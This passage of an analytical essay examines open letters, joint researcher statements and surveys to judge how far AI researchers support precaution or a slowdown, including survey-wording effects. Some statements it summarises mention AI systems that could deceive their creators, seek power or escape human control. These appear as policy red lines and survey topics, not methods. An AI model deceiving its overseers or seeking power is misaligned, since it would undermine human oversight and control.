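If the tools existed, Gao would probably want to use them long before Hadfield or Moore would. They agree on building the tools, but for different reasons, which makes this an incompletely theorized agreement on a practice. They do not agree on when to slow down, and on that point the letter is another lowest common denominator. The agreement on tools is also partly untested, because nobody has yet had to accept a particular tool and its drawbacks.

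Few of the comments mention irreversibility directly. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta wrote of an "irreversible concentration of power", a permanent loss other than extinction. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown or pause would themselves put control of AI into a few hands.

### Documents that researchers drafted together

#### Science and the international dialogues

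*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, went further than the 2023 Statement. It first appeared in October 2023 and was published in *Science* in May 2024. The dangers it lists include an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. It recommends that governments prepare to halt development if systems show worrying capabilities, and that companies commit in advance to specific safety measures if specific dangerous capabilities appear. These are third-level requests because the restraint depends on a condition. The co-authors include David Krueger and Anca Dragan, who now leads AI safety work at Google.

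The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have produced stricter proposals. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The red lines are capabilities that no system should have. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarizes them as a ban on developing systems that can autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators, among other things.

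Noema also published the statement from the next meeting, held in Venice later that year. Under it, developers of the most advanced systems would also have to demonstrate to their national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. Together, the two statements amount to a ban on those capabilities until safety is shown. They define what to forbid more precisely than the superintelligence statement does, and they allow other AI development to continue.

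The latest statement in the series deals with more immediate dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the participants expect people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The participants asked states to coordinate against cyberattacks and biological misuse, protect critical infrastructure and strengthen safeguards on the most advanced models. Tsinghua's account mentions loss of control as a further challenge but does not mention any limit on development. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed both this statement and the earlier red lines in Beijing. The difference is probably due to the London meeting's narrower subject, since the three are unlikely to have become less cautious.

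The Singapore Consensus of 2025, which came out of an international conference in that city, lists priorities for technical research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Researchers from rival countries and companies could agree on it, but that doesn't show they would accept a slowdown, because research priorities belong at the second level.

#### The 2026 paper on automated AI research

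The most informative joint document may be *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, who had already signed the call for a prohibition, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which AI systems compress years of AI progress into months or less.

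Whether such an acceleration is possible depends partly on the returns to research effort, which the authors call *r*. If AI systems do all the research, each advance in software enlarges or improves the automated workforce, but further advances become harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the first effect is stronger, and slows down if *r* is below 1. The authors cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

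The estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1, and the authors describe mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent the acceleration. They nevertheless use the same reasoning as the Rio Declaration and urge policymakers to prepare, because the stakes are high and an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

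The authors warn that loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to humanity's marginalization or extinction, and that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins. They never use the word "irreversible", but the second warning is about losing future choices, the first of the two meanings of irreversibility that Sunstein distinguished.

On restraint, the paper offers options that policymakers "should consider". They include:

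- safety requirements that companies must meet in order to continue development or deployment
- limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given period
- ways to verify compliance with future agreements to slow AI progress
- procedures for pausing particular research workloads in data centres

The authors also ask policymakers to weigh the downsides of delayed progress and the danger of abuse. A government could, for example, use a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except one it favours.

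These options are more concrete than anything in "Pacing the Frontier", but they don't quite reach the third level because the authors set no trigger. They want governments to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but admit that they leave a precise definition to future work. An author who would halt automated research tomorrow and one who would wait for much stronger evidence could both agree to this list.

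### The same researchers across several texts

The table shows which of these documents nine prominent researchers signed or co-wrote. It uses public author and signatory lists where available, and press reports or institutional announcements elsewhere. For instance, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) names the participants in the first IDAIS statement, and FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists several of the later signatures. "Not found" means that these sources neither confirm nor rule out a signature. "Not eligible" means that the person was not an employee of an AI company, and only such employees could sign "Pacing the Frontier".

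| Researcher | Pause letter, 2023 | Bengio and colleagues | IDAIS statements | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Not found | Author | Beijing, Venice | Signed | Not eligible | Author |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Author | Oxford, Beijing, London | Signed | Not eligible | Author |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Author | Oxford, Beijing, London | Not found | Not eligible | Not an author |
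| Andrew Yao | Not found | Author | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, London | Not found | Not eligible | Not an author |
| Dawn Song | Not found | Author | Oxford | Not found | Signed | Author |
| Anca Dragan | Not found | Author | Not found | Not found | Signed | Not an author |
| Jakub Pachocki | Not found | Not an author | Not found | Not found | Signed | Author |
| Jack Clark | Not found | Not an author | Not found | Not found | Signed | Author |
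| Dario Amodei | Not found | Not an author | Not found | Not found | Signed | Not an author |

Hinton and Bengio have signed a call for prohibition and also co-written a 2026 paper that only lists options to consider. A joint document shows the least that its authors accept, and some of them may want much more. The paper's mild wording is therefore not good evidence that Hinton's own position is mild.

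The confirmed signatures at the fourth and fifth levels in the table all belong to academics. The laboratory leaders are listed only for texts that would not oblige their companies to slow down immediately. This pattern is expected if people are less willing to sign texts that would require more sacrifice from them. It also fits a disagreement about facts, since a laboratory leader might believe that slowing down alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. "Pacing the Frontier" similarly says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

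Some laboratory employees go further than the letter they signed. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, had argued for restraint months before the letter in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. His basic argument is that safety work takes time, and that humanity will be destroyed if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe.

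More than three years separate the pause letter from "Pacing the Frontier", which complicates the comparison because AI systems became far more capable in that time. Several commenters mentioned the speed of recent progress, and one cited the attack on Hugging Face. Some people who would have refused any such letter in 2023 may have signed in 2026 because they had changed their minds, not because the request was weaker.

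These texts suggest that many prominent AI risk researchers, including some who run laboratories, want the world to have the ability to restrain AI development before it is needed. The 2023 Statement could not establish this. Their position is precautionary because they want to prepare for a danger they consider uncertain. They have not agreed on what should trigger the restraint, and there is little sign that the laboratory leaders among them would accept it today.

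The gaps in the table are much weaker evidence than the signatures. Hinton, for example, still worked at Google when the pause letter appeared. People join a joint paper by invitation, so Russell's absence from the 2026 paper doesn't show what he thinks of it. Any laboratory employee not named as a signatory of "Pacing the Frontier" could be one of the 267 anonymous ones.

People also sign late. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as a signatory, although his name is not on the 28 July copy. Altman's name is not on that copy either, but the day after the letter appeared, he told reporters that pacing AI as it becomes more capable was "in everyone's interest".

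## The AI Impacts surveys of machine learning authors, 2016 to 2024

Unlike an open letter, a survey also reaches people who disagree or have barely thought about the subject. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine learning authors in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

### How the survey works

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

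The earlier rounds were smaller, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, and covered only two of the conferences. The 2023 respondents from those two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest, so surveying more conferences probably doesn't explain the changes between rounds.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, or an equivalent reward, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Grace and colleagues had first offered the money to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%, and the group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate. Payment matters because an unpaid survey tends to attract people who already care about its subject.

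Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short. For example, 1,329 people answered the question about safety research. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Because the subsets were random, each should resemble the whole group of respondents, apart from chance differences. With 1,329 answers, chance could move a result of 70% by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction.

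AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers therefore predate the security incidents and open letters of 2026. The 2024 percentages below come from a summary by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, and anyone quoting them should check them against the original report. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

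### Support for more safety research

Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. They defined such research as any AI-related research that aims mainly at minimizing the potential risks of AI systems and not at improving their capabilities. Their examples were:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret
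- studying long-term existential risks
- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI

Some respondents saw a fifth example, methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models. It made no significant difference to the answers, so Grace and colleagues combined the two groups.

The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from about 47% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Most of the increase had happened by the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so publicity around those events cannot be the main cause. Portfolio gives 72% for 2024. Respondents judged priority relative to the level at the time, and safety research had grown since 2016, so those who wanted more of it in 2023 were probably asking for a higher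 level than those who wanted more in 2016.

The definition is so broad that a researcher worried about biased hiring software and one who expects extinction could both ask for more safety research. Respondents also didn't have to say what society should spend less on. The question therefore tests the second level of commitment in its least demanding form.

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The share was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. In 2024, according to Portfolio, false information was still the leading concern at 83%, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

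Much of the support for safety research may therefore come from people who mainly worry about harms that society could recover from. This is uncertain, since a respondent could call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous or because it is likely.

#### Alignment compared with other problems

Support was weaker when a question mentioned alternatives. Grace and colleagues summarized Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, in which an advanced system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". 41% of respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. A majority considered it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

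These answers are consistent. A problem can be important but too difficult to make progress on yet, or important only once systems become much more capable. Somebody can also want more safety research without wanting more alignment research, since alignment is only part of the field. But the alignment question was the only one in which researchers compared safety work with what they and their colleagues already do, and they did not favour the safety work.

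### The preferred pace of progress

When respondents to the 2023 survey chose the pace of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic, Grace and colleagues gave them an instruction: "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." The full answers were:

| Preferred pace | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
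| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

If every project slows equally, no careless rival gains a lead, so respondents who followed the instruction must have had another reason for not choosing a slower pace. They might have wanted the benefits of AI sooner, doubted that extra time would make anyone safer, or thought the danger too small to justify a delay.

Respondents still reported only what would make them optimistic, not what they would vote for or accept as insurance. Someone who preferred the current speed might still have agreed to a slowdown if other people wanted one. The options included neither a complete halt nor a pause that depends on a trigger, so the answers don't measure support for the third or fifth level of commitment. The "current speed" was also fast in October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4, so respondents who chose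 it were not asking for slow progress.

For 2024, Portfolio reports that 34% preferred slower progress, 29% the current pace and 34% faster progress. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. If these figures are right, the group that favoured slowing didn't grow, but more of its members wanted progress to be much slower. But the three main shares add up to only 97%, and rounding alone can't explain the gap. Portfolio may have omitted some answers or made a small error, so differences of a few points between the rounds are not reliable.

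### Wanting safety research without a slowdown

The 2023 figures can be used to calculate how many respondents accepted the second level of commitment but did not prefer the fourth. Each question went to a random subset of respondents, so it is reasonable to treat the subsets as one population in this calculation, although doing so could shift the result by a few points.

Of this population, 70% wanted more safety research and 34.7% (4.8% + 29.9%) preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress also wanted more safety research, 35.3% (70 − 34.7) would have wanted more safety research without preferring a slowdown, which is just over half of the supporters of safety research. The true figure could be as high as 65.3%, which is everyone who did not choose a slower pace.

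At least 8.4% of respondents must have wanted both more safety research and faster progress, because the shares who wanted each, 70% and 38.4%, add up to 108.4%.

The same calculation with Portfolio's figures for 2024 gives at least 38% who wanted more safety research but not slower progress (72 − 34). Support for safety research in either survey therefore doesn't imply support for slowing down. The survey didn't ask respondents to explain their choice of pace, so it can't show whether they share a precautionary principle.

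### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Grace and colleagues asked about the worst outcomes in several ways. One group of questions concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which closely matches the meaning of "irreversible outcome" in the earlier sections. Each respondent received one of three versions. The 2023 results were:

| Event whose probability respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Answers |
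|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause such an outcome | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The medians in the first and second rows are inconsistent. Inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more probable than the whole category. Yet respondents who received the narrower question gave the higher median. Naming a specific route to disaster may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The numbers are better evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously than of how large the risk is.

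Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question doubled to 10% in 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median jumps when the middle respondent moves from one popular answer to the next. Across the three versions in 2024, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, compared with about 41% to 51% in 2023, depending on the version. A modest shift could therefore have pushed the median from 5% to 10%.

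AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, also acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment. Some mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments. The split between extinction and disempowerment matters less for precaution than it might seem, because both are permanent, but headlines that mention only extinction misreport the answers.

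#### High risk estimates and a preference for speed

In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Grace and colleagues found that 57.8% gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, but only 34.7% preferred slower progress. If we again treat the respondents as one population, at least 23.1% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5% and did not prefer slower progress.

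Respondents' hopes for AI may explain this. In answer to the same question, 68.3% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Gardiner's precautionary principle does not apply to people who expect enormous benefits from AI, so they could accept the principle and still want faster progress.

Confidence that people will understand the systems is a less likely explanation. Only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading systems in 2028 could know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 82% thought that some leading systems in 2043 would probably find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents could still have doubted that AI would take control. The trait they considered least likely in the 2043 systems was taking action to gain power, which is central to many arguments that AI could cause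 human extinction.

Researchers who worry about AI do not necessarily identify with the people who campaign about it. When Grace and colleagues asked how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 54.7% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

### Whether the questions presuppose the risk

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, objected that the survey's questions presuppose the risk. If so, the answers could make researchers look more worried than they would in an ordinary conversation.

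The objection applies best to the question about long-run outcomes, because respondents had to assume that machines better than people at every task will exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. The researcher's overall estimate of an extremely bad outcome from such machines is 2.5%, but the survey records 5%. A journalist who leaves out the assumption will report twice the researcher's estimate.

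The three questions about extinction or disempowerment do not contain that assumption, and their medians were still 5% or 10%. AI Impacts has also responded to the broader complaint that the survey focuses too much on existential risk. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because they disapproved of it. Even if the least concerned 5% had quit, and the least concerned 5% of the remainder had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%.

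These replies deal well with the suspicion that the questions drove sceptics away, but they are less convincing about how the questions influenced the people who stayed. Asking for the probability of extinction implies that it is worth estimating, and somebody who would never have raised the subject may write down 5% out of politeness or uncertainty. When another team asked researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

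Dietterich's objection is much weaker against the results that matter most for precaution. The definition of safety research refers to "potential risks", but these include risks as ordinary as biased software, which few researchers would deny. The question about pace does not mention risk.

### People who did not reply

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts invited responded to the survey. The 70% of respondents who wanted more safety research make up 0.15 × 70 = 10.5% of everyone invited. If none of the nonrespondents agreed with them, true support among those invited would be 10.5%. If all of them agreed, it would be 10.5 + 85 = 95.5%. The survey can't narrow this range without some assumption about the nonrespondents.

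Neither extreme is plausible. Overall support for more safety research would fall below half only if fewer than about 46% of nonrespondents wanted it, compared with 70% of respondents. A majority of the whole group would prefer slower progress only if about 53% or more of nonrespondents did, compared with 35% of respondents. Differences this large are possible, but only if opinion strongly affected who replied.

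AI Impacts argues that it did not. The invitation was vague, so few people could have known what the survey contained. Some probably recognized Grace's name or followed links to earlier rounds, but when AI Impacts sent invitations under different names and logos in 2022, it saw no systematic difference in response rates. AI Impacts considers a 15% response rate normal or high for a survey of this kind, since an analysis of 199 surveys suggests that about 10% is typical for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a normal response rate is not evidence against bias, because other surveys may be biased too.

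The best evidence comes from a direct comparison by Grace and colleagues, who used public information to look up 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person on the list. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. The average response rate was 15%, so roughly 9% of industry researchers and 10% of highly cited researchers replied.

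Some of these differences should have had little effect. Women, for example, made up only about a tenth of the list. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia, compared with 5% among those from North America and Europe, so a more balanced sample might have looked slightly more worried. Grace and colleagues checked whether such characteristics went with particular beliefs, but only beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive and how good or bad it would be. The check is therefore less reassuring about the 70% and the 34.7%, which are preferences about what society should do.

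#### Safety researchers and people who refuse

AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and that a few wrote to make sure their colleagues had been invited. To estimate how many could have taken part, it used a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer for those with a particular interest in the subject.

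As a deliberately unfavourable test, suppose that all of these people wanted more safety research and slower progress. Removing them from the sample lowers support for safety research from 70% to about 67%, and support for slower progress from 35% to about 27%. This exaggerates the problem, since many of the 10.3% are surely not safety researchers and a fair sample would still contain some who are. But it suggests that the figure for slower progress is more vulnerable to bias from enthusiastic volunteers.

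AI Impacts has a better check on the extinction estimates. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, so people with a strong interest in AI risk can't be responsible for that result.

Grace and colleagues' preprint is less clear about respondents who had thought more about the subject. In one table, 71% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, but in another, the same group's median estimate is 5%. The two figures cannot both be correct, which makes the 71% too unreliable to quote.

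Some people may also refuse because they dislike the survey or its likely use. In 2024, AI Impacts offered a link where people who did not want to take part could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI. AI Impacts thinks such people are unlikely to make up as much as 10% of non-respondents. If they did, and none of them wanted more safety research, the 70% would fall to about 64%, assuming the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

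Another reason to suspect bias is that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports a great deal of work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts replies that it has found funding easy to obtain, so it has little reason to please any particular donor, and that it spends much of the money on rewards meant to reduce bias. Respondents also split evenly over the pace of AI progress, which gives little support to the claim that researchers want a slowdown.

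### The missing laboratory staff

The most important gap is probably the shortage of researchers from the laboratories that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio says the 2024 survey probably under-represents these researchers because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Industry's low response rate in 2023 suggests that those on the list may also be less likely to reply.

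It is hard to predict how answers from staff at the leading laboratories would change the results. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia, and that people in industry were slightly more hopeful about extremely good outcomes. But "industry" includes many companies that do not build frontier systems. Staff at the leading laboratories have seen newer models than anyone else, which could make them more worried, but they would also lose more from a slowdown than most academics would.

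The laboratory employees who later signed "Pacing the Frontier" selected themselves, so their letter cannot replace a survey of randomly chosen laboratory staff. AI Impacts could learn more by running such a survey, but it would first need a list of staff, and published papers no longer provide one.

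## Other surveys of AI researchers, and how wording changes the answer

AI Impacts wrote the questions in all four of its rounds, so its results may partly depend on its wording. Other teams have asked AI researchers about the same subjects in different words, but their samples and dates also differ, so comparing the surveys can't isolate the effect of wording. Still, about the same share of researchers wants more safety research under two quite different definitions of it, while opinion about the pace of AI progress seems to depend heavily on the question.

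### Safety research under another definition

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Respondents were more often academics and had fewer citations than a sample of 446 people who did not reply.

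Zhang and colleagues asked "How much should AI safety research be prioritized" relative to today, giving industry, academia and governments as examples of who might prioritize it. 68% of respondents chose "more" or "much more". AI Impacts had found 47% in 2016, but Zhang and colleagues warned that a change of definition might explain some of the difference. The AI Impacts definition included research on long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues' examples were about making AI systems sturdier, easier to trust and more likely to do what their operators want, and didn't mention extinction or any other disaster.

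The new definition probably made little difference. In 2023, AI Impacts used a definition very close to the 2016 one and still found 70% support. The milder definition may instead have inflated support in 2019, with opinion later rising to match, but that would require two effects of about the same size.

An engineer who cares only about selling products that work could easily want more research on robustness and trustworthiness. The 68% is therefore even weaker evidence of precaution than the AI Impacts figure. Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years. Researchers rated making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" as less important than the American public did, so their majority support for more safety research does not show that they are more cautious than other people.

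Another of their questions is more informative because it asked researchers to accept a burden on their own work. Under "pre-publication review", if a paper might have harmful effects, its lead and senior authors would discuss the ethics of publishing it for at least an hour, and might decide to withhold parts of it. Zhang and colleagues told respondents to consider the resources this would take, including researchers' time. 59% agreed that research institutions should practise such review, although only 20% agreed strongly. Support was higher among those who wanted to give safety research more priority, so some of them were also willing to accept a small burden.

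An hour of discussion is a very small sacrifice compared with a slowdown. In a different case, 31% of respondents said they would make a much larger sacrifice, resigning or threatening to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. But the question was hypothetical, and a researcher can object to such weapons because they are designed to kill, without being especially cautious about uncertain harms.

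### Agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that develops software for handling human language. The survey asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Among the 327 respondents with at least two recent publications in the field's main venues, 36% agreed.

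The statement described harm on the scale of an all-out nuclear war but called it only "plausible", so a researcher who put the chance at 2% could reasonably have agreed or disagreed. It also covered only decisions made by AI systems, so a respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus might have disagreed and still expected a catastrophe. Humanity might recover from an all-out nuclear war, so the 36% who agreed were not necessarily thinking of an irreversible outcome. Their agreement shows concern about the risk, the first level of commitment, but not what they would give up to reduce it.

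A poll in October 2026 produced a much higher figure from a similar-sounding question. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that an AI system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% considered this very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. The total, 63.7%, compares with 36% in the 2022 survey. AI had advanced greatly in the meantime, but the Cybernews question was also easier to agree with, because a "major risk" need not end in catastrophe and hesitant respondents could choose "somewhat plausible".

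### Prompted concern and unprompted worry

All the questions so far ask respondents to react to a stated danger or remedy. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers working in academia, industry and government in more than 90 countries. One of its questions left the subject open by asking, "What worries you most about AI?"

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account of the answers, covers 3,718 responses. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk, which the team defined as a fear of "catastrophic or irreversible harm" from advanced AI. The share was about the same in academia and industry. Karanam concluded that researchers' worries were more immediate and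 more varied than stories about extinction suggest.

Karanam describes 3.4% as the share of researchers who were *most* worried about existential risk, but the percentages for all the topics add up to about 137%. The team must have counted some answers under several topics, so 3.4% is the share of answers that mentioned existential risk at all.

The team also sorted the answers by hand, and several neighbouring topics could contain similar fears. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, the development of superintelligent or sentient systems for 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety for 1.6% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. One answer in the safety group was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most tasks.) If no answer fell under two of these topics, the five together would make up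 12.0%, a generous upper limit that is still only about half the share that mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

#### The same survey with a list of concerns

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other respondents were unconcerned about existential risk. The UCL team also asked about particular concerns, and Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* gives the results:

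| Concern | Share when asked about it | Share who mentioned it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77% | 8.8% |
| Use of personal data without consent, or privacy | 65% | 4.0% |

The categories in the second row don't match exactly, but that can't explain such a large gap. About sixteen times as many respondents were concerned about personal data when asked as mentioned privacy unprompted. The 4.0% is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers don't care about privacy, and the 3.4% is equally poor evidence that they don't care about extinction. We also can't estimate prompted concern about extinction by multiplying the 3.4% by nine or sixteen, because the ratio differs between topics.

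An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it misses real concerns that aren't the first to come to mind, and people with several worries may write down only one. A prompted question measures what people will accept as a concern once somebody has raised it, including things they had never thought about and may forget by the next day. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the AI Impacts survey, which asked researchers for a probability of extinction.

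That omission matters a great deal for precaution. Few homeowners would name fire if asked what worried them most about their house, yet most of them pay for fire insurance. Similarly, a researcher who gives extinction a 5% probability might worry mainly about misinformation, which is already happening, and still support expensive measures against extinction. Unprompted answers are probably a better guide to which researchers will campaign about a risk, while prompted answers come closer to showing what precautions the rest might accept if somebody else proposed them.

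When respondents choose from a short list, the results fall somewhere in between. Cybernews asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, and 37.9% of its respondents chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentration of power, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI systems, according to Playtech. The last figure is about five times the 4.0% who mentioned alignment and control in the UCL survey. Events between 2024 and 2026 may have contributed to the increase, but the list would also have contributed, because misalignment was one of a few options rather than one of some fifty topics that people could have thought of themselves.

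In the UCL survey's open question, only 1.6% of respondents said they worried about rapid development, and only 1.0% worried that progress might stall. Researchers do take sides on the pace of development when a survey asks them to, but most probably don't have a settled opinion about it. That would make their answers unusually sensitive to the question's wording.

### The pace questions side by side

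The table compares the UCL and Cybernews questions with the AI Impacts question about the pace that would make respondents most optimistic. It paraphrases the questions, as Tech Brew and Playtech do. The 2024 figures for AI Impacts come from Portfolio.

| Survey | Question | Less speed | In between | More speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Which pace would make you most optimistic, if every project changed speed equally? | 34.7% slower | 26.9% current speed | 38.4% faster |
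| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | 34% slower | 29% current speed | 34% faster |
| UCL, summer 2024 | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | About 40% no | About 31% neither | 29% yes |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | What should happen to the pace of frontier AI development? | 39.2% slow it, 15.7% pause it temporarily | 25.5% keep it | Not reported |

A researcher might think the current pace is about right, want companies to test each new system thoroughly before release, and accept a pause of a few months after a serious accident. She would disagree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, because thorough testing takes time, so the UCL survey would count her among the opponents of speed. AI Impacts would put her in the middle, because the current speed makes her most optimistic. Cybernews would also put her in the middle if there had been no recent serious accident.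 If one had just happened, she might choose a temporary pause, and headlines would then include her in the majority for slowing or stopping AI.

One of her colleagues wants medical AI to advance faster but the most powerful general-purpose systems to advance more slowly. AI Impacts asked about AI progress as a whole, so he might sincerely answer that he prefers somewhat faster progress. He would be just as sincere in telling Cybernews that he wants slower progress, because it asked only about frontier systems.

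Respondents also don't seem to take the wording literally. Anyone who prefers the current pace or a slower one should disagree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 63% (34 + 29) preferred one of these, yet only about 40% of the UCL respondents disagreed with the statement. The samples differ, but the surveys took place within months of each other. Most likely, many people hear "as quickly as possible" as a question about whether they favour AI, and those with mixed feelings choose the neutral answer.

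Researchers can oppose developing AI as fast as possible without being pessimistic about it. Tech Brew reports that 9% of the UCL respondents saw more risks than benefits in AI, while 54% saw more benefits than risks. Since 40% opposed the fastest possible development, at least 31% did so without seeing more risks than benefits. These people might have a precautionary attitude, since they would give up some speed in a technology they expect to be worthwhile on balance, or they might just dislike careless work.

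In the UCL survey, about half of the respondents (51%) thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and they were more likely than the others to favour fast development. This also fits poorly with the idea of shared caution, since we might expect researchers with a strong commitment to caution about irreversible outcomes to be more hesitant if they foresee the most powerful systems. People who believe in AGI also tend to expect more from it, and the UCL respondents who thought it inevitable did see more benefits relative to risks. In Gardiner's terms, they care a great deal about gains above the minimum.

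### How much the Cybernews poll can support

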